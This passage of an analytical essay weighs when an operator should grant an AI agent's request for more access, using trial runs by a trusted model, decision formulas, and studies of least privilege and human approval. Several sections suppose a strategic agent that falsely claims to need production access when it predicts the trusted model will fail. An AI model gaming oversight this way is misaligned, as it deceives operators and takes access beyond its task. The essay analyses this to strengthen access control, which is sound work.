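| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 0 | 4.5 | 82% |

The difference between ratios of 29 and 19 comes from a single task. With only two failures in 58, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's failure rate runs from about 0.4% to 12%, so its true ratio could be anywhere from 8 to more than 200. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Gemma 4 is much clearer. Gemma 4 solved more than three quarters of the feasible tasks, but its failures would be far weaker evidence that the agent needs more access.

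Peng expected the zeros in the third column, because no documented command could reach the goal of an infeasible task and the instructions told the agents to report that they were unable to do it. The zeros therefore mainly confirm that Peng had classified the tasks correctly and that the scoring did not reward false reports. They are not strong evidence that agents cannot do infeasible tasks, but they don't weaken the calculation much, because the ratio depends almost entirely on the 58 feasible tasks.

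Those tasks were easier than most disputed ones. Many required only a few requests, and the manual described the command that would work. When Peng cut the manual to a bare list of commands, the ratio for Opus 4.8 fell to about 7. In a dispute over access, the alternative route may be undocumented. A ratio of 29 is therefore better treated as what a strong model can achieve on short, well-documented tasks than as a typical value.

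### How fast the gap opens

A trusted model that is capable enough for today's requests may not be capable enough for next year's. An operator might choose an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because it can run on the operator's own machines and its developer can't change or withdraw it. This makes it easier to keep testing the same model for a long time, though it doesn't make the model well behaved. The model will usually be somewhat less capable than the best available.

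In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AISI, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In longer exercises on simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited a more recent AISI estimate of four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

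METR's curve can be used to estimate how much sensitivity is lost from such a delay. The time horizons METR measures have recently doubled about every four months, so a model four months behind has about half the requesting agent's horizon. The table assumes that the task is feasible, that the requesting agent would solve it 80% of the time, and that β is 0.6.

| Trusted model's delay | Its horizon as a share of the requesting agent's | q | Ratio of a failure |
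|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 4 months | 50% | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 30% | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 13% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 24 months | 2% | 0.10 | 1.1 |

By this estimate, a failure by a trusted model four to seven months behind still carries some weight, but a failure by one two years behind carries almost none. This is an extrapolation, because AISI measured only cybersecurity and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. An operator who upgrades the working agents but keeps the same trusted model will move down the table as the gap widens, even if the trials stay the same.

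The change can also be more sudden than a smooth curve implies. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built as its hardest test. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated only in June, never completed it.

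The result comes from one network with no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. It still clearly shows that two models from the same company can differ greatly in their ability to do a task. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the trusted model and GPT-6 Astra as the requesting agent, q for that task would have been close to zero. An operator who started out 50% confident in Astra's claim that it needed more access would have stayed at about 50%, even after Sol had failed many times.

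The older model was also slower. Help Net Security gives a median run time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A 15.4-hour limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, although every run it finished was a success. An operator should therefore not base the trial's time limit on how long the requesting agent would need.

### Agents ask for access on hard tasks

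Even a carefully measured q can be too high for the tasks that reach a trial. An agent that finishes a task with its existing tools doesn't request more access, so most requests come from tasks the agent struggled with. Those tasks are likely to be hard for the trusted model too.

In a set of feasible tasks that is half routine and half hard, the trusted model might solve 70% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. If the requesting agent can handle the routine tasks and asks for more access only on hard ones, the relevant q is 0.1. An evaluator who used the overall figure would give a failure a likelihood ratio of 1.67 and raise their belief that the agent needs more access from 50% to 62.5%. The correct ratio is 1.11, which raises it to 52.6%.

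This can happen even when the agent is honest. If the agent is stronger than the trusted model and has made a real effort, its own failure already shows that the task is hard.

The shop should therefore try to measure q on past requests where an agent asked for access and someone later finished the job without it. There may not be many. If the trusted model solves one out of ten such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.3% to 45%, which puts the failure ratio between 1.0 and 1.8. That range is wide, but even its upper end would be too low to treat a failure as strong evidence.

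A strategic agent could make the problem worse. If it wanted production access for another purpose, it might wait for a feasible task that it expected the trusted model to fail, then claim that it needed the access for that task. It would need to predict the trusted model's abilities, which is easier if that model is old and has many published results. In the extreme case, the agent makes false claims only where q is zero, so a failed trial gives no information.

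Economists study a related problem called costly state verification, in which one party knows something that another can check only by paying for an inspection. Standard models usually assume that the inspection reveals the truth. A trial run reveals it only when the trusted model succeeds, so an agent with a false claim could still be granted access even if the operator tests every request.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let G be what the access is worth to the agent and L what it loses if a trial exposes a false claim. If the operator grants access after every failed trial, a false claim is worth making when:

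(1 − q) × G > q × L

To deter the agent, the loss would have to be at least 1.5 times the value of the access if q is 0.4, and at least nine times the value if q is 0.1. It is unclear what would count as a loss to an AI agent, or whether agents would respond to one, so the formula is more useful as a reason to raise q than as a way to set penalties.

The operator can make it harder for the requesting agent to predict whether a trial will fail by not telling it which trusted model will run the trial, and by sometimes changing the model. The operator can also run the trusted model on a random sample of ordinary tasks. If the model does much worse on tasks where the agent asked for access than on other tasks of similar length, the agent may be choosing to ask when it expects the model to fail. But the agent may also be asking because it finds those tasks hard for reasons other than their length.

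### Using a stronger trusted model

The obvious way to raise q is to choose a better model. In Peng's study, replacing Gemma 4 with Sonnet 4.6 would have raised the ratio from 4.5 to 19. Longer tasks require much larger improvements. For the eight-hour task, going from GPT-5's horizon to one of 16 hours raises the ratio from 1.3 to 2.8. At one doubling every four months, that takes about 11 months of progress. The operator would have to trust a model nearly a year newer to move from 57% to 74% after one failure. Because more capable models are harder to trust, the added risk could outweigh the benefit.

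Running a cheap model many times is a poor substitute for running a more capable one, because extra runs do little for tasks beyond the model's ability. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an operator could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on AISI's 32-step network exercise as a closed model released seven months earlier.

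### Testing only the disputed step

An agent that asks for more access has often finished part of the job, and the only dispute is whether the next step is possible without that access. The operator can give the trusted model just that step. Suppose an eight-hour task contains a disputed step that would take a person 15 minutes. On METR's curve, q is 0.25 for the whole task and 0.87 for the step, so testing only the step raises the ratio from 1.3 to 7.8 with the same model.

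In the shop's case, the agent might say that it needs real orders because it can't reproduce the fault in staging. The disputed step is then to create a staging order whose invoice comes out wrong, so the trusted model doesn't have to correct the program or get the existing tests to pass. If it succeeds, the shop can give the order to the requesting agent, which no longer has its stated reason for needing production access and can continue the harder work itself.

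A failure on the step is evidence only about that step. Another route may avoid it, such as finding the double rounding by reading the code instead of reproducing the fault. The ratio of 7.8 therefore applies to the claim that nobody can create the order without production access, and gives less support to the claim that the whole task requires that access. An agent could also describe the step so narrowly that it requires the permission by definition. Before starting the trial, an engineer should check that the job depends on the step.

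Some tasks don't divide neatly into steps. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A trusted model that starts in the middle lacks that history. A step that an expert finishes quickly because of an insight can also be hard for a model. The shop can test this by taking similar steps from old bugs and counting how many the trusted model solves.

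### Using several models

A second trusted model helps if it can solve tasks that the first one can't, but Peng's results show that it may not. If the three models had failed independently, all three would have failed the same feasible task only about once in 2,500 tasks. But Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 also failed the two tasks that Opus 4.8 failed. The three models therefore failed together on 2 of 58 tasks, and their combined ratio was 29, the same as for Opus 4.8 alone.

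The two shared failures had ordinary causes. In one, Opus 4.8 created a saved view in a document archive but left out some of the required settings. In the other, it had to change the photo library's configuration through an API that accepted only a complete set of settings. It sent four incomplete versions and got an error each time. Models that learn from similar material may well share such weaknesses.

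Other pairs of models complement each other better. Assuming all 199 programming tasks in TensorBench were feasible, a failure by the best agent has a ratio of 2.8. That agent and a second one both failed only 31 of the tasks, so a joint failure has a ratio of 6.4. An operator can make the same count on past tasks, and should choose the second model that solves the most tasks the first one failed, even if another candidate has a higher overall score.

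A joint failure counts only if the operator trusts every model in the group, but a verified success counts whichever model produced it.

### Asking a human expert

A person can be a far better test than any available model. On the long computer jobs in *OS-Marathon*, a person's failure would have a ratio of 5.7 if all the tasks were feasible, compared with 1.1 for the best agent's failure. But METR could not get a successful human attempt for about 24 of the 170 tasks in its original suite and had to estimate how long they would take.

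Hiring an engineer to do the task costs the most on tasks where the trusted model is weakest. The model's failure on an eight-hour task is almost worthless as evidence, but an engineer would need at least a day of paid work to do the whole task. It therefore makes sense for the engineer to read the failed runs first. In the photo library task, someone who saw the four error messages about an incomplete configuration could probably have assembled a complete one within minutes. If the trusted model then finished the task, the result would be a valid success.

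If reading the logs turns up nothing, the engineer can spend an hour on the disputed step. The shop should choose an engineer who hasn't recently worked with the production database, because anything they remembered from it could spoil the result.

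## Deciding on the request after the trial

If the trusted model succeeds and the fix passes its audit, the shop can refuse the request and use the fix. If the trusted model fails, the shop still has to decide. It needs to know whether the bug will get fixed if it refuses, rather than whether production access is strictly necessary, because a method that works without that access doesn't help the shop if nobody finds it.

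In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, several agents left tasks unfinished, although ordinary tools could have completed every task. With no signal, DeepSeek-v3.2 ended about a third of the 544 scenarios without calling any tool, and Llama-3.1-8B called a nonexistent tool in 96 of the 544.

### A rule for granting access

Let V be the value of finishing the task, C the expected harm of granting the permission, and d the probability that someone finishes the task without it. Assume for now that an agent with the permission always finishes. Granting is then worth V − C on average, and refusing is worth d × V. The shop should grant the permission if:

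(1 − d) × V > C

The left side is what the shop loses on average by refusing. If the necessity claim is true, d is 0, but the shop should still refuse the permission unless the task is worth more than the expected harm.

The shop can measure V and C in pounds or any other unit, as long as it uses the same one for both. C is usually harder to estimate, and a vendor's risk labels may not help much. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's scale places a permission that opens 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) at the same level as one that opens 11.

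An average can also hide a ruinous risk. A guaranteed loss of 50 and a 1% chance of losing 5,000 both give a C of 50, but the second could close the shop. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, sets limits first. The agent may act only if the expected loss is below a threshold and a loss above that threshold is unlikely enough. The loss from acting must also be no greater than the loss from holding back.

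The shop cannot grant some permissions on its own. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that no benefit, however large, can outweigh a lack of authorisation. If the shop has promised customers that no AI will read their orders, it should keep the promise or ask them to agree to change it, even if the fix would be valuable.

### One decision worked through

Suppose the fix is worth 100 units and the expected harm of production access is 50. The shop estimates a 50% chance that the access is necessary and, if it isn't, an 80% chance that the requesting agent will manage without it. So d, the chance of getting the fix without the access, is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. Refusing would lose 60 units on average, more than the expected harm of 50, so the shop should grant the access.

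Before granting the access, the shop could run a trial with a q of 0.25, which is about what METR's curve gives for GPT-5's time horizon and an eight-hour task. The trial would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13. If it fails, the chance that the task is possible without the access drops from 50% to 43%, and d drops to about 0.34. Refusing would then lose 66 units, so the shop should still grant the access.

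A failed trial could not have changed this decision, because the shop would have granted the permission anyway and a failure makes it less likely that the work will get done without it. The trial's whole value comes from the possibility of success, which would give the shop its fix without the 50 units of expected harm. That possibility is worth 0.125 × 50, or about 6 units, before subtracting the cost of the trial.

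The 80% is a guess, and a failed trial is a reason to lower it, because the task may be hard for the requesting agent too. At 60%, d after the failure would be 0.26 and the decision would be the same. An operator with enough past tasks could measure the figure instead. The tool *Aletheia* (2026) tests the permissions that coding agents' instruction files ask for by running an agent on the same task with all the permissions and then with one removed. The task counts as done if the agent is refused, changes its plan and still produces working code.

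The decision is more sensitive to the assumption that access guarantees a fix. If the agent would finish only 90% of the time with production access, granting it is worth 90 − 50, or 40 units, the same as refusing was worth before the trial. The shop should therefore ask the agent what it would look up in production and how that would help it find the fault.

### When a trial is worth running

The table varies the expected harm and the sensitivity and keeps the other figures the same. It gives the value of the trial in the same units as V, before subtracting the trial's cost.

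| Expected harm (C) | Decision without a trial | After a failure, q = 0.25 | Value of the trial | After a failure, q = 0.9 | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grant | Grant | 1.3 | Grant | 4.5 |
| 50 | Grant | Grant | 6.3 | Grant | 22.5 |
| 63 | Refuse | Grant | 4.9 | Grant | 25.4 |
| 80 | Refuse | Refuse | 2.5 | Grant | 16.0 |

A failed trial can change the decision in a close case. If the harm C is 63, the shop would refuse without a trial, because refusing loses only 60. After a failure with a q of 0.25, refusing loses about 66, so the shop should grant the access. With that q, a failure changes the decision only when C is between 60 and about 66. With a q of 0.9, the range is 60 to about 93.

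When the harm is 80 and q is 0.25, the shop refuses whether or not it runs the trial. The trial is still worth 2.5 units, because the trusted model may find a fix that the requesting agent would have missed.

When the harm, C, is only 10, the trial is barely worth running. If fixing the invoices is worth £1,000 to the shop, a trial with a q of 0.25 is worth £12.50, which wouldn't pay an engineer to build the copy of the environment. With the same q, a trial that costs 3 units is worth running only when C is between 24 and about 65.

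Doctors use similar limits to decide when to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds introduced by Pauker and Kassirer. Below the lower one, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies this to a tuberculosis test and concludes that a further test is useful only if its result could move the patient across the treatment threshold. Unlike a tuberculosis test, which cannot cure the patient, a successful trial run also completes the task, so a trial can be useful even when a failure would not change the decision.

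### Between refusal and full access

The table compares five choices the shop has after the failed trial, using a C of 50 for full access. The figures for the last three are invented, but an operator can fill in the same columns with its own estimates.

| Choice | Chance the task gets done | Expected harm | Other costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 34% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Grant full access | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
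| Run a better trial, and grant full access if it fails | 100% | 37 | 5 | 58 |
| Lend recent orders with the names removed for an hour | 85% | 10 | 2 | 73 |
| Have an engineer look up the faulty orders | 90% | 2 | 10 | 78 |

In the better trial, the second model is assumed to solve 60% of the feasible tasks that the first model failed. This trial works better than granting the access immediately, but in this example, granting a small amount of well-chosen access works better than both.

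Operators seem to prefer requests for narrower permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 81.3% were more likely to grant access if its scope was clearly bounded, and 98.1% were more comfortable with read-only access. But 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Real orders contain sensitive customer details, so the shop should remove those as well as write access.

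A task may have several smallest sufficient sets of permissions, each allowing different operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found this in roughly 30% to 33% of Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of Google ones. The shop might find that access to either the orders table or the archive of past invoices would be enough. Someone then has to judge which would do less harm if misused.

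Software can draft the narrower permission, though not yet reliably. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task and predict which of 15 permissions it requires, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. In a test on 100 invented office tasks, limits based on the user's department reduced exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission is, by 27.9% compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. Adding the model's predictions increased the reduction to 84.4%.

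That figure also counts permissions the system should have left in place. The model denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this rate below 10% while meeting a standard for precision, and no setting met both requirements. An agent whose permissions come from such a system will often have a good reason to ask for more, so its operator should start by assuming a higher probability that a request is necessary.

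Larger models also make both kinds of mistake. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, on the AuthBench benchmark, frontier models withheld access that tasks required and granted access that was unnecessary.

**Temporary permissions.** *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent hold a small set of permanent permissions and temporarily receive others from a wider set that its owner has approved. In the paper's example, a temporary permission lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each minute of temporary access uses up part of a budget, and the agent can see how much an action would use before choosing it. If the budget can't cover a request, the system passes the request to the owner instead of refusing it.

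They illustrate this with a coding agent that has to repair a failed software build. It borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute to find the cause, then write access for another six at 14 units a minute, and returns both. The job costs 93 units. Borrowing read and write access together for 20 minutes would have cost 240 and given the agent write access for more than three times as long.

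A session may never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The shop's bug report may quote customers' emails, which are untrusted, and real orders are sensitive. Under this rule, an agent that has read both could not send anything out of the shop, even after giving up its access to the orders.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose these numbers to illustrate their design, which they have not tested on real agents. They also note that an agent can disclose data within seconds, so cutting the shop's loan from a day to an hour would reduce C by much less than a factor of 24.

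A time limit also needs a system that enforces it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions still had that access when reopened. The shop would do better to issue a database password that expires.

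An engineer can do the step that needs more access. For example, the engineer can give the agent three orders with wrong totals, after removing the customers' names. This gets the invoices fixed without the agent touching the database, though it doesn't show that the task was possible without production data. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already work this way. One preferred to delete files personally if the agent's reason was sound, and another would probably change system settings by hand. The engineer should write the query or at least read it closely, because running an agent's query unread gives the agent much the same access under the engineer's name.

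### Asking a person to approve each action

The shop could instead grant the access and have someone approve every query. Commercial agents rely heavily on this kind of approval. Michael and Roesner found that these agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. With the "Needs approval" setting switched on in Claude's chat application, Claude still created an email draft without asking.

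People who see many prompts approve nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

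If all of the shop's expected harm came from commands like these, human approval would reduce C from 50 to about 43, and the classifier would reduce it to about 5.5. The classifier would probably reduce it less in practice, because a query that copies customers' details can look like an ordinary one. Anthropic also sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own code.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily stop people from approving excessive access. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of these seven. Another group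 first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81.4% of their rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about.

People could pay more attention to a decision after a trial run than to a routine prompt. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from users rejecting plans that are safe but that they dislike. Still, a person seems more likely to read a request carefully if it comes once a week, with the trial's results and a narrower alternative, than if it is the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.

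After granting access, the shop can check the log for actions the task didn't require and exclude them from the next grant. The program that Wu and colleagues built for agent skills found 93% of such actions, and 93% of the actions it flagged were excessive.

### Refusing by default

The simplest alternative to estimating V, C and d for every request is to refuse unless a trial has failed and someone has made a specific case for the access. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), gives the main argument for this. Wrongly granting a permission gives an attacker more to exploit, while wrongly denying it only makes the agent worse at its task. A refusal is also easier to undo, since the shop can grant the access the next morning but can't take back a leaked customer list.

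Refusal also protects the shop against an agent that asks for more access only when it expects the trusted model to fail. Such an agent gains nothing from a failed trial if the shop never grants access on that basis alone.

However, denying a permission may make a task fail altogether rather than just make the agent slightly worse, as could happen when Noyan's model withheld something the task required. The value lost depends on the task. A shop that sends out wrong invoices for another month may lose more than it would have risked by sharing a few anonymised orders. *Permission Denied* (2026) presents a way to measure this loss in advance. It adds restrictions on network, file and administrator access to existing tests of coding agents, then compares success and cost with unrestricted runs.

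Blanket bans can be especially disruptive to legitimate work. Noyan tested a rule that removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files, with the task-reading model switched off. In the data department, the rule reduced weighted exposure by 13.6% but blocked 31.1% of legitimate tasks. All 28 blocked tasks required web access and none required uploaded files, so the rule blocked them only because the agents had permission to read those files.

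People also bypass controls that get in their way. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Gusto, a company that uses the product, said constant prompts had been pushing its engineers towards that mode. If the shop refuses every request, an engineer with a deadline may eventually give the agent their own password to the whole production database.

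Refusing by default therefore makes most sense for permissions whose misuse nobody can undo, such as sending payments, deleting records or reading customers' private details. When access is limited, easy to withdraw and exposes little, the likely loss from refusing it is often larger than the likely harm from granting it. The agent has no reason to write to production for the shop's bug, so the shop should refuse that part of the request without waiting for a trial. If all six attempts fail and the logs suggest no other route, the shop should have an engineer pull a few faulty orders before it considers letting the agent read the database.
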